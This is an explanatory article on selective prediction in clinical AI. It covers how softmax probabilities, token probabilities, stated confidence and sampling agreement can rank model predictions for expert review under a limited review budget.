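# Using Model Confidence Scores to Decide Which Clinical AI Predictions Experts Review

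## The review problem and the numbers a model gives

Confidence-based review divides work between an AI model and the clinicians who check it. The model labels every case. Software then uses the model's output to compute a number meant to rise with the chance that the label is right, and clinicians focus on the cases where that number is low. Researchers call the number a confidence score and the wider method selective prediction, in which a prediction stands if its score passes a threshold and a person takes the case otherwise. The method appeals to hospitals because of the volume of cases they handle. Chest radiography is the most common imaging examination in the world, and *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) links rising demand for it to reporting delays in many health systems.

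In a hypothetical hospital, a model sorts 1,000 radiology reports a day into "no follow-up", "routine follow-up" and "urgent follow-up", and clinicians can check 100 of them, which is the review budget. The other 900 predictions stand without review. Their share of the total, 90 per cent, is the coverage, and their error rate is the residual error. If the model gets 50 of the 1,000 wrong, clinicians who pick their 100 at random would catch about five errors and miss about 45. A perfect ranking would put all 50 errors first and leave half the budget unused. A useful score catches more errors than random selection, but a bad one can catch fewer.

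### From logits to probabilities

The model in this example is a classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list. The last layer of a neural-network classifier produces a raw number for each label, called a logit. A logit has no unit and can be negative or large. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*).

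Suppose report A gets logits of 4, 1 and 0 for no, routine and urgent follow-up. The exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 58.32, and dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Report B gets logits of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.3, so its probabilities are 0.490, 0.363 and 0.147. Both reports get the label "no follow-up". A system that stored only labels would treat them the same, although the model gives report B roughly a one-in-seven chance of needing urgent follow-up.

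The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding 100 to all three changes nothing. A gap of 3 between two logits makes one label about 20 times as probable as the other, and a gap of 0.3 makes it about 1.35 times as probable. Because the exponential grows quickly, fairly small changes in the logits can push a softmax output close to 1, which is one reason to be careful about treating that output as the chance that the label is correct.

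There are three common ways to boil a set of probabilities down to one score:

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities (no, routine, urgent follow-up) | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 0.490, 0.363, 0.147 |
| Top probability | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Margin | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Entropy | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The top probability is the largest of the set. The margin is the largest minus the second largest, so a near-tie gives a margin close to zero. Entropy is the sum of each probability multiplied by its logarithm, with the sign reversed. For report B, with natural logarithms, that is 0.350 + 0.368 + 0.282 = 1.00. The maximum for three labels is 1.10, reached when each has a probability of one third, so report B is fairly close to an even spread. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, use this measure on intensive-care data and defer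 a case to an expert when its entropy exceeds a threshold.

All three scores put report B ahead of report A for review, but they do not always agree. Suppose one case has probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Both have the same top probability. The first is much more doubtful by margin (0.01 against 0.25), but the second is more doubtful by entropy (1.04 against 0.74). Which case a clinician should review first depends on the labels. A near-tie between two diagnoses with the same treatment may hardly matter, while a near-tie between "no follow-up" and "urgent follow-up" matters a great deal. With only two labels, the scores always agree because all three measure how far the probabilities are from an even split.

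Language models, which produce text instead of picking from a short list, need further steps before they yield a comparable score.

### Three queues that look alike

Many clinical models make a single yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung. They usually output one logit, and the sigmoid function, a two-label version of softmax, converts it into a probability of disease. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 4.6 becomes 0.99.

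A model's disease probability is different from its confidence. At a probability of 0.5, the output favours neither answer, and entropy is at its two-label maximum of 0.69. At 0.99, entropy is only 0.06, so the model is confident, and the patient may need a chest drain within the hour. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) gives the general rule that probabilities near 0 or 1 indicate high confidence and those near 0.5 indicate low confidence. The same list of disease probabilities can therefore produce at least three different review queues, which people often confuse.

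| Probability of collapsed lung | Top probability | Uncertain cases first | Suspected urgent disease first | Removal of low-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | joint last | 1st | stays |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 2nd | 2nd | stays |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1st | 3rd | stays |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 3rd | 4th | stays |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | joint last | last | candidate |

A queue that puts the most uncertain predictions first is meant to catch the model's mistakes. It ranks a patient with a 0.99 probability of having the condition and one with a 0.01 probability together at the bottom, because it uses only the probability of the more likely label, which is 0.99 for both.

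An urgent-first queue is meant to save time, and it sorts cases by the disease probability itself. Under the US federal rule on radiological triage software, which FindLaw reproduces, the device alerts clinicians to time-sensitive images but "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and the standard of care remains the default for every case. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classification page, such a device passes on nothing from its image analysis beyond the triage and the notification. When a commenter asked how software that suggests an order for a clinician's worklist would be classified, the agency replied in the Federal Register (2020) that it was likely a triage device. A radiologist still reads any case the software misses, so the worst outcome is a later reading, though that delay can be serious for a patient with a collapsed lung.

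With removal, no one reads the image at all. A press release from RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Danish study of 1,961 patients from four hospitals, which estimated how many unremarkable chest X-rays software could correctly clear without adding diagnostic errors. The study's lead author, Louis Lind Plesner, described an "autonomous normal report without a human in-the-loop". Storey and colleagues tested a milder version, in which X-rays that the software classes as normal could move to the back of the reporting queue. In this silent trial, the software ran without influencing care. Over twelve months at five hospital sites of Britain's National Health Service, it classed 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal, and expert review found 31 clinically significant misses. The published miss rate of 0.05 per cent is those 31 misses divided by all the X-rays. For a hospital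 considering removal, the relevant denominator is the 12,422 X-rays that might go unread, which gives a miss rate of 0.25 per cent.

Hospitals can combine review queues. For critical conditions such as sepsis, Kompa and colleagues suggest that physicians could focus on patients predicted with high confidence to be in danger and also look further at those whose predictions are uncertain. But the two priorities can conflict. In the hospital with 1,000 reports and 100 checks, reviewing the most uncertain reports first leaves every report ranked below the hundredth unread, including high-confidence findings of disease. If the hospital wants people to review those findings, it has to route them separately.

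### Right order and true numbers

A score can be good in two separate ways. It discriminates well if it ranks correct predictions above wrong ones, and it is well calibrated if its values are accurate as probabilities. Guo and colleagues illustrate calibration with 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. Discrimination depends only on the order of the scores. If correct predictions mostly score 0.62 and wrong ones mostly score 0.61, the score discriminates well even if those values are inaccurate as probabilities.

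A model can rank patients well and still give probabilities that are far too low. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) show this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women it reached an AUROC of 0.91, meaning that given one random patient with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, the model gives the malignant case the higher probability 91 per cent of the time. Dividing every probability by 100 would not change the order, so the AUROC would still be 0.91. But a common recommendation is to perform the more extensive operation when the probability of malignancy reaches 10 per cent. After the division no woman could score above 1 per cent, so every patient with cancer would fall below that threshold.

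The hospital with 100 checks a day can use the order of the model's scores to choose which reports clinicians review, but it needs calibrated scores to judge how accurate the labels on the rest are. Say the 900 unread reports have an average top probability of 0.99. If the scores are calibrated, about nine errors remain. If the model is overconfident and only 96 per cent of those labels are right, 36 remain. The clinicians would review the same 100 reports in both cases, and nothing on their list would show them which case applied.

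In yes-or-no disease models, the confidence score depends on how far the predicted probability is from 0.5, so ranking cases by uncertainty requires some calibration, at least around that midpoint. Dividing every probability by 100 would not change the order of an urgent-first queue, but it would reorder an uncertain-first queue. The highest-risk patients, originally scored at 0.99, would now score 0.0099. Because every other score would be even further from 0.5, they would rank as the most uncertain cases. Milder distortions cause smaller errors of the same kind. If only one in five patients scored at 0.5 has the disease, most patients at the top of the uncertain-first queue will not have it.

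AUROC can also mislead because the term can refer to different comparisons. For ADNEX, it measures how well the model separates patients with cancer from those without, and the 95 per cent figure on the FDA page for triage software likewise measures how well a device finds disease. A review queue needs a score that separates the model's correct predictions from its incorrect ones, which a high AUROC for detecting disease does not guarantee. Lechuga López and colleagues warn that a model that discriminates well between patients can still have misleading confidence, so that reviewers receive relatively safe cases while those that needed review pass through.

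### Where the method comes from

The theory of when a model should decline to answer is older than the neural networks hospitals now apply it to. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, trace it to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. The later one, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gives the best possible rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to answer, and relates how often it declines to how often it errs. The rule rejects a case when its top probability falls below a threshold, which depends on the penalty for a rejection relative to an error. In the two-label example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), that penalty is 0.2, so the rule rejects every case with label probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. It accepts a prediction with a probability of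 0.88 just as it accepts one with 0.96, because both are above that range.

Chow also showed that, if the true probabilities are known, the error rate follows directly from the pattern of rejections. This would let a hospital work out its residual error without checking any unread cases, but a trained network only estimates those probabilities.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested how well the top softmax probability from ordinary classifiers separates correct predictions from wrong ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the classifier erred about 5 per cent of the time, and the AUROC for detecting its errors was 0.93. For a simpler model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, the AUROC was 0.82. The probabilities ranked predictions well but were badly inflated,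 with wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 averaging 80 per cent. The paper therefore offered the top probability as a baseline for other methods to beat.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two grounds for rejecting a case. These are ambiguity, where the model cannot reliably tell which label fits, and novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data. Softmax has no obvious way to represent novelty, because it divides all the probability among the labels it is given. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it assigned a digit with an average probability of 91 per cent. Real digits mostly scored higher still, so the top probability separated them from noise with an AUROC of 0.90, but a reviewer who saw only the 91 per cent would have had no reason to check the case.

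## Extracting a confidence score from different kinds of model

To rank cases by confidence, a hospital has to save the model's probabilities when it runs. For a classifier that gives each case a single label, this takes little effort. The software stores all the softmax probabilities, not just the predicted label, and computes the top probability, margin or entropy from them. Models that give a case several labels need a rule for combining scores. Getting a confidence score from a language model is harder, because it assigns probabilities to pieces of text, and these can differ a lot from the probability that a diagnosis is right.

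### One label or many

A yes-or-no classifier may not choose the label with the higher probability, because its cut-off may not be 0.5. Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, trained an image classifier to find wrist fractures in children and set its cut-off at a fracture probability of 0.329. A child scored at 0.40 would get the label "fracture", although "no fracture" has a higher probability, 0.60. The software should save 0.40 as the confidence score, not 0.60, because 0.40 is the probability of the label it gave. If the classifier is well calibrated, most children scored at 0.40 have no fracture, so these labels belong near the top of a review queue meant to catch errors. The low cut-off produces more of these false alarms but fewer missed fractures.

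A chest X-ray can show several findings at once, so a multi-label classifier produces one logit per finding and converts each with its own sigmoid. The results do not have to add up to one. An X-ray might score 0.90 for fluid around the lung, 0.70 for an enlarged heart and 0.02 for a collapsed lung. With a cut-off of 0.5, the labels are "present", "present" and "absent", and their confidence scores are 0.90, 0.70 and 0.98.

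A hospital could keep a separate queue for each finding, but if clinicians review whole images, the software has to combine the scores. Taking the lowest, 0.70, ranks the image by its most doubtful label. Multiplying all three gives 0.62, which is the chance that every label is right if the scores are calibrated and the errors are independent. The difference between the two results grows with the number of findings. With 14 findings at 0.99 each, the lowest score is still 0.99 but the product is 0.87, so about one such image in eight would have at least one wrong label. The product is only a rough guide because errors on the same image often occur together, for instance when the image is blurred.

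### Language models that choose from a list

A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, and softmax turns these into token probabilities. To use the model as a classifier, developers put a letter beside each permitted answer, ask for the letter alone, and read the logits at the point where the letter comes next. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, and Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, both apply softmax to the valid letters only. With three options, the probability of A is

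p(A) = exp(zA) / [exp(zA) + exp(zB) + exp(zC)]

where zA is the logit for "A". Logprobs work equally well in place of logits, since the two differ by the same amount for every token at that position. From here the model behaves like any single-label classifier. Hossen and colleagues, for example, rank cases by the margin between the top two letters.

Restricting the probabilities to the valid letters hides how much total probability the model gave those letters. Suppose a model gives A, B and C token probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, with the last 0.10 spread over the rest of its vocabulary. These become 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11 when restricted to the three letters. For another report, the model might give the letters only 0.06, 0.02 and 0.01, because the most likely next token starts a sentence or a refusal, yet the restricted probabilities would be the same. The software should therefore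 also save the total probability on the valid letters, which is 0.90 for the first report and 0.09 for the second, and send the second to a person.

### Token probability against stated confidence

A language model can also give a confidence figure in writing when asked, which is much easier to obtain than a logit. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared these written figures with token probabilities on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. They asked nine models for an answer letter and a confidence figure from 0 to 100, and recorded the letter's token probability without restricting it to the valid options. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, ranged in accuracy from 56.5 per cent for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to 89 per cent for OpenAI's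 GPT-4o.

Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did in all nine models. In the study's table, the AUROC for token probability ranges from 0.70 for GPT-3.5 to 0.87 for GPT-4o, though the text gives 0.71 as the lowest value. The AUROC for stated confidence ranges from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, which is about as good as guessing, to 0.70 for GPT-4o (the abstract gives 0.52 and 0.68). Stated confidence did so badly partly because the models mostly gave figures between 80 and 100, in multiples of five, whether or not they were right.

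For each score, the researchers picked the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers. Their published rates imply the following review workloads:

| Model and score | Answers sent for review | Errors caught | Accuracy of unreviewed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, token probability | 28% | 87% | 98% |
| GPT-4o, stated confidence | 38% | 74% | 95% |
| GPT-3.5, token probability | 46% | 63% | 73% |
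| GPT-3.5, stated confidence | 7% | 9% | 61% |

With GPT-4o, token probability catches more errors than stated confidence and requires fewer reviews. With GPT-3.5, stated confidence is close to useless because it performs about as well as random checking, where reviewing 7 per cent of answers would catch about 7 per cent of the errors. Token probability works better for GPT-3.5, but the model gets 40 per cent of the questions wrong, and more than a quarter of the answers left unreviewed are still wrong. These figures are probably slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same questions they tested them on.

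The best thresholds for token probability were between 0.91 and 1.00. GPT-4o's threshold rounds to 1.00, so even an answer with a token probability of 0.99 may need expert review. Software that rounds these probabilities to two decimals would lose much of the ranking of answers by confidence.

Such high thresholds also reflect overconfidence, which Bentegeac and colleagues found in every model. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was under 10 percentage points for GPT-4o but over 40 for Phi-3-Mini. They also report the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. GPT-4o got 0.09 with token probability and 0.10 with stated confidence. Giving every GPT-4o answer a confidence of 0.89 would also get about 0.10, so the token probabilities were much more useful for ordering the answers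 than as literal probabilities.

Entropy over the answer options did as well as the token probability of the chosen letter. Changing the prompt made little difference, but the language of the questions mattered more. On questions from mainland China, the AUROC of token probability fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for the smallest Llama model.

In this study, token probability helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones on the US questions, where the larger models reached AUROCs above 0.80. Stated confidence carried little information about correctness in most of the nine models, and neither did token probability in the small models on Chinese questions. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) therefore overgeneralizes when it lists the study among the evidence that a medical model's confidence, including confidence taken from token probabilities, "carries little information about whether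 it is right".

### What later comparisons add

The comparisons published in 2026 also rely heavily on older models. Haupt and colleagues showed 2,298 wrist X-rays from 1,000 children to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked each model whether there was a fracture and how confident it was. Gemini gave a confidence score of 90 for 99.4 per cent of the images. Claude's average confidence score was 79.0 when it was right and 79.2 when it was wrong.

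GPT-4o's confidence figures averaged 56.1 when it was right and 65.4 when it was wrong. It mostly gave high numbers with "yes" and low numbers with "no", as if it had been asked how likely a fracture was. The researchers, however, converted each answer into a fracture score by using the stated figure for "yes" and subtracting it from 100 for "no", so a "no" with a figure of 10 became a fracture score of 90. The resulting AUROCs for finding fractures were 0.49 to 0.52 across the three models, against 0.905 for the trained image classifier, measured per patient. A better conversion would hardly have helped GPT-4o, because its yes-or-no answers were no better than chance. Still, anyone who asks for a confidence figure should specify whether it means the probability of disease or the probability that the answer is correct.

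Dang and colleagues compared token probability with stated confidence in seven models that read images, using six sets of multiple-choice questions on general, scientific and professional subjects. Token probability was usually better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On a general test called MMBench, GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.91 with token probability and 0.70 with stated confidence. Stated confidence did better for several open models on MMMU-Pro, a harder set of questions from many professional fields. InternVL2.5-4B, for example, had an AUROC of 0.32 with token probability and 0.78 with stated confidence. An AUROC of 0.32 means that wrong answers tended to have higher token probabilities than right ones, so a review queue built on that score would do worse than random selection.

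Stated confidence also did well in some tests of open-ended diagnosis. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 ways of scoring confidence on three sets of medical cases, using Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1. Stated confidence separated right from wrong diagnoses better than the other kinds of score on the two sets built from doctor-patient conversations. It did poorly on the third, which used licensing-exam cases with the answer options removed.

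Token probability is the better default when the model picks from a list, but these reversals are large enough that a hospital should compare both scores on its own task first. Stated confidence may also be unavailable. When Tang and Chen fine-tuned a model to give only answers and then asked it for probabilities too, it gave no usable confidence figure in any of 726 cases.

### Free text

When a model writes a diagnosis in its own words instead of choosing a lettered answer, the software has to combine the probabilities of the tokens into one score. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of that exact wording. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens, corrects for length. The minimum uses only the probability of the least probable token.

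| Text | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens at 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 9 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 49 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 100 tokens at 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the second row, one token has a probability of 0.5. If that token decided between "benign" and "malignant", the whole answer is about as uncertain. The geometric mean is still 0.92 because the nine high-probability tokens outweigh the uncertain one, and adding more high-probability tokens raises it to 0.98. The product drops when one token is uncertain, but it also falls as the answer gets longer. A hundred tokens at 0.99 have a product of 0.37, which is lower than that of the ten-token answer with the uncertain token. The minimum avoids both problems, although it can send a case for review over a trivial choice of wording, such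 as "shows" or "demonstrates".

Medical terms make the averaging problem worse because they often split into many tokens. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a model produced the wrong diagnosis "anticholinergic toxicity" as five tokens. Its confidence was very low for the first token, "Ant", but the remaining tokens were nearly certain to follow, which raised the average to 0.754.

Bentegeac and colleagues saw a similar loss even with lettered answers. They tested perplexity, a score based on every token in the response, including the fixed phrases of the answer template. For the larger Llama model, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.84 for a score based on the answer letter alone. Where the software can identify the tokens that express the decision, it should score only those.

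The same diagnosis can also be worded in several ways, a problem that no method of combining the tokens can fix. A model that is certain of a heart attack may split its probability between "heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "MI", which makes each wording look doubtful. This may partly explain why token-based scores are so erratic on free text. In Ren and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1, entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 on the exam cases and 0.50 on one of the conversation sets.

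Hospitals can avoid much of this by asking for structured output, in which the model fills in named fields such as tumour stage. In *CeRTS*, Schimmelpfennig, Bhattarai and colleagues (2025) search for all the likely ways of completing this output and use the probability of each to score confidence. If a model writes stage "IIIA" with a probability of 0.48, the search can show whether "IIIB" was close behind at 0.45 or whether the remaining probability was scattered over unlikely values. In tests of eight open models on discharge summaries from patients with lung cancer, this approach separated right from wrong extractions better than an earlier leading method for every model, and was better calibrated for most.

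### Models that reason before they answer

CeRTS struggled with DeepSeek-R1, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning the model writes before its answer. If a model has just written two paragraphs that end with "so the answer must be B", the letter B is almost certain to come next. Its token probability then measures how well the letter fits the reasoning and is a poor indicator of whether the reasoning was sound.

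Suppose a model's reasoning leads to B in 60 per cent of runs and to C in the other 40 per cent. In each run, the chosen letter gets a token probability of 0.99 and the other letter gets 0.01, so any single run gives a confidence score of 0.99. The model's overall probability of answering B is the probability of each possible chain of reasoning times the probability of B after that chain, summed over all chains. Here that is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. The final letter's token probability does not reflect the uncertainty about which chain of reasoning the model will produce.

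One response is to turn the reasoning off, as Hossen and colleagues did with the Qwen3 models, so that the letter comes straight after the question. This gives a cleaner score, but the score applies to the answer the model gives without reasoning. If the hospital uses the reasoned answer, the two answers may differ, and the score is weak evidence of whether the one in the patient's record is correct.

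### Repeated sampling

The other response is to run the model several times and count how often it reaches the same answer. This estimates the 0.60 in the example directly and needs only the text of the answers. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an AI agent that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and then names a diagnosis. The researchers ran the agent five times on each of 551 emergency cases and measured how similar the five diagnoses were in meaning. This agreement score had an AUROC of 0.86 for telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. The geometric mean of the token probabilities in the diagnosis had an AUROC of 0.75, even when averaged over the same five runs.

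They then simulated a review policy. With an agreement threshold of 0.90, the agent kept 272 cases, three of which were wrong, and sent for review the 279 cases that contained the other 49 errors. Token probability did worse even at its strictest threshold, where the agent kept only 22.5 per cent of cases and was right on 97.6 per cent of them, compared with 98.9 per cent of the much larger group kept using agreement.

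Agreement also reflected missing information better than the token scores did. When the researchers removed the patient's history from the simulation, accuracy fell from 90.6 to 70.2 per cent. Agreement fell sharply too, while the token scores barely changed, and for pneumonia they rose.

Five runs used about five times as many tokens as one, so a hospital with 1,000 reports a day would pay for 5,000 runs. Fewer runs save money but leave more errors unreviewed. In the example above, where the model reaches B 60 per cent of the time, three runs would all give B in 22 per cent of cases, and five runs would in 8 per cent. At a threshold of 0.90, Zhang and colleagues found seven errors among the unreviewed cases with three runs, three errors with five runs and one with ten.

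In this study, cases with high token probability and low agreement contained a disproportionate share of the errors. Repeating only the cases with low token probabilities would require fewer runs but would miss those errors.

Agreement between runs cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. On a harder set of published case reports, agreement had an AUROC of 0.72, and the agent consistently gave some wrong diagnoses, such as multiple myeloma in a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland. Ren and colleagues describe a related problem with vague symptoms. A patient who reports only a fever might have flu, a cold or pneumonia, but a model whose training data features flu most often may output flu in every run.

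### Access to token probabilities

Repeated sampling is also a fallback when a company does not release token probabilities. In May 2024, Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini for this reason, while OpenAI's interface provided token probabilities for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dang and colleagues describe token probabilities as readily available through standard interfaces, but the only closed models in their main comparison are GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from OpenAI. Ren and colleagues ran their token-based methods only on Llama-3.1, whose weights are public, and scored GPT-4.1 from its output text alone.

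Before buying a commercial model, a hospital should send a test request to the exact version it plans to use, with the same reasoning settings, and check that the response includes the data needed for a confidence score. A model's successor may not provide the same data.

Hospitals that run an open-weight model on their own computers can read every logit, and may lose little accuracy compared with using a closed model. In Zhang and colleagues' emergency cases, the open model Qwen-3.5 was right 90.0 per cent of the time, against 90.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

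### Training a model to output decision probabilities

All these methods extract a confidence score from a model that learned to write text. Tang and Chen instead trained a model, OmniMed-Jev, that writes no text and gives probabilities for a list of permitted answers. They started from MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model from Google that reads images. The prompt contains the image, the question and the candidate answers, with a special marker after each candidate. A small added network takes the model's internal state at each marker and produces one logit per candidate, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The model can choose between diagnoses, decide whether each of several findings is present, or place a measurement on a scale.

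For comparison, Tang and Chen trained a second copy of MedGemma on the same 23,558 cases to write its answers as text. They reconstructed its probabilities by summing the logprobs of the tokens in each candidate answer and applying softmax across the candidates. The table shows the results on 726 test cases. Average residual error is the error rate among the most confident answers, averaged over all levels of coverage.

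| Task | Calibration error (ECE), text model | ECE, OmniMed-Jev | Average residual error, text model | Average residual error, OmniMed-Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Chest X-ray findings | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Counting blood cells | 0.42 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Heart and eye measurements | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

OmniMed-Jev was better calibrated than the text model on all four tasks, but it was not clearly more accurate on any of them. It was worse at counting cells, where it was off by 2.5 on average, compared with 2.1 for the text model.

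The evidence that OmniMed-Jev ranks cases better is weaker than it looks in the table. On chest X-rays, its average residual error was about one-twentieth of the text model's, but the text model was scored on much less accurate answers. It had learned to list all the findings in one line, and Tang and Chen asked it about each finding separately to reconstruct its probabilities. Its top answers to those questions were right only 52 per cent of the time, against 94 per cent for OmniMed-Jev. When it used its normal format, its lists were almost as good as OmniMed-Jev's.

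A random ordering gives an average residual error equal to the model's overall error rate, so that rate is a fairer baseline for each model. The text model's ranking cut the average residual error from 0.48 to 0.25, and OmniMed-Jev's cut it from 0.06 to 0.01. OmniMed-Jev still did better, but much of the twentyfold gap between the two models reflects the text model's poor answers to questions in an unfamiliar format. The counting result has a similar flaw, because the reconstruction never gave the correct count the highest probability even though the text model wrote the exact count in 13 per cent of cases.

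If a model labels 14 findings on each X-ray with 94 per cent accuracy per finding, and its errors are independent, only about four X-rays in ten would have every label right, so experts would still have many to review.

OmniMed-Jev had advantages besides its output format. Splitting each X-ray into separate findings gave it 155,729 training targets from the same cases, and it had the extra network. The test cases came from the same sources as the training cases, so the results do not show how reliable its confidence scores would be at another hospital.

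Shuffling the order of the candidates changed about one classification answer in ten. When Tang and Chen added "none" to the list of candidates, the model gave "none" an average probability of 0.40 when the model's answer was right and 0.17 when it was wrong, the reverse of what a reviewer would want. They report no test of rescaling the text model's probabilities using a set of cases with known answers, which might have closed much of the calibration gap without training a new kind of model.

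## Choosing cases under a limited review budget

When every prediction has a confidence score, a hospital can use software to sort cases from lowest to highest confidence. Clinicians then review the cases in that order until their time runs out.

In this example, the hospital again has 1,000 radiology reports a day and time to check 100, but its model is less accurate than before. The reports fall into three bands.

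| Confidence band | Reports | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 21 |
| Middle | 200 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 40 |
| Low | 100 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 40 |

The model makes 101 errors. The 100 reports in the low band use up the whole review budget, and a reviewer who is never wrong would find 40 errors there, compared with about 10 in 100 reports chosen at random. The 900 unread reports still contain 61 errors. Of these, 40 are in the middle band, which would take another 200 reviews to check, and 21 are in the high band, which would take 700.

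Many cases can tie when a score takes only a few values, as with the model that stated a confidence of 90 for nearly every wrist X-ray. If more cases are tied at the cut-off than the budget allows experts to review, the software should choose among them at random. Otherwise an arbitrary factor, such as time of arrival, will determine which cases are reviewed, and experts might never review those of patients scanned in the evening.

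### A fixed budget or a fixed threshold

Sorting a day's reports by confidence means waiting until they have all arrived. A hospital that wants to decide on each report as it arrives can instead set a confidence threshold and review every report that scores below it.

It is easy to convert a review budget into a confidence threshold using past data. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a system that extracts yes-or-no findings from reports of spinal MRI scans and ranks its predictions by how far each probability lies from 0.5. For a pilot study, they wanted people to review 30 of 540 test predictions, so they set the threshold at the score of the 31st least certain prediction, which left exactly 30 below it.

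The number of reports below a fixed threshold will vary on new data. In the 1,000-report example, a threshold between the low and middle bands sends 100 reports to clinicians. Suppose a new reporting template lowers the model's confidence scores, and the next day 160 reports fall below the threshold. If the threshold determines which reports are reviewed, clinicians have 60 extra reports to check. If the budget is fixed at 100, they leave 60 reports unreviewed whose scores would have qualified them for review the day before.

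*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for both kinds of rule. The system it describes uses a language model to suggest drug combinations for children with epilepsy in Uganda. The system computes its confidence score by combining the suggestions made under several versions of a prompt, without using logits. A suggestion counts as right if it matches what the treating physician prescribed, which may not be the best treatment.

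| Visits that skip specialist review | Cohort A: coverage | Cohort A: agreement | Cohort B: coverage | Cohort B: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of at least 0.90 | 33% | 94% | 40% | 96% |
| Confidence of at least 0.85 | 56% | 86% | 56% | 92% |
| Most confident half | 50% | 90% | 50% | 95% |

At a threshold of 0.90, specialists would see 670 of every 1,000 visits in the first cohort and 600 in the second. At 0.85, the workload is the same in both, but the disagreement rate among unreviewed visits is 14 per cent in one cohort and 8 per cent in the other. The same threshold can therefore produce different workloads and disagreement rates in different groups of patients. Rajesh and colleagues chose these thresholds in hindsight, and note that a clinic would have to set its own threshold before use and keep checking it.

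A hospital can combine the two rules by setting a threshold with a daily cap. It should also record how many cases below the threshold experts did not review, because that number measures the shortfall in its review capacity.

### Residual error and the risk-coverage curve

As clinicians review more cases, coverage (the share of cases left unreviewed) falls. The error rate among the unreviewed cases also falls, provided the confidence score ranks errors better than chance.

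| Reports reviewed | Coverage | Errors left | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 101 | 10.1% |
| 100 | 90% | 61 | 6.8% |
| 300 | 70% | 21 | 3.0% |

A risk-coverage curve plots residual error against coverage. A hospital can use it to find the residual error its review budget would leave, or the budget it needs to keep residual error within a chosen limit. Keeping residual error to no more than 5 per cent takes about 207 reviews, assuming that the score does not distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones within the middle band.

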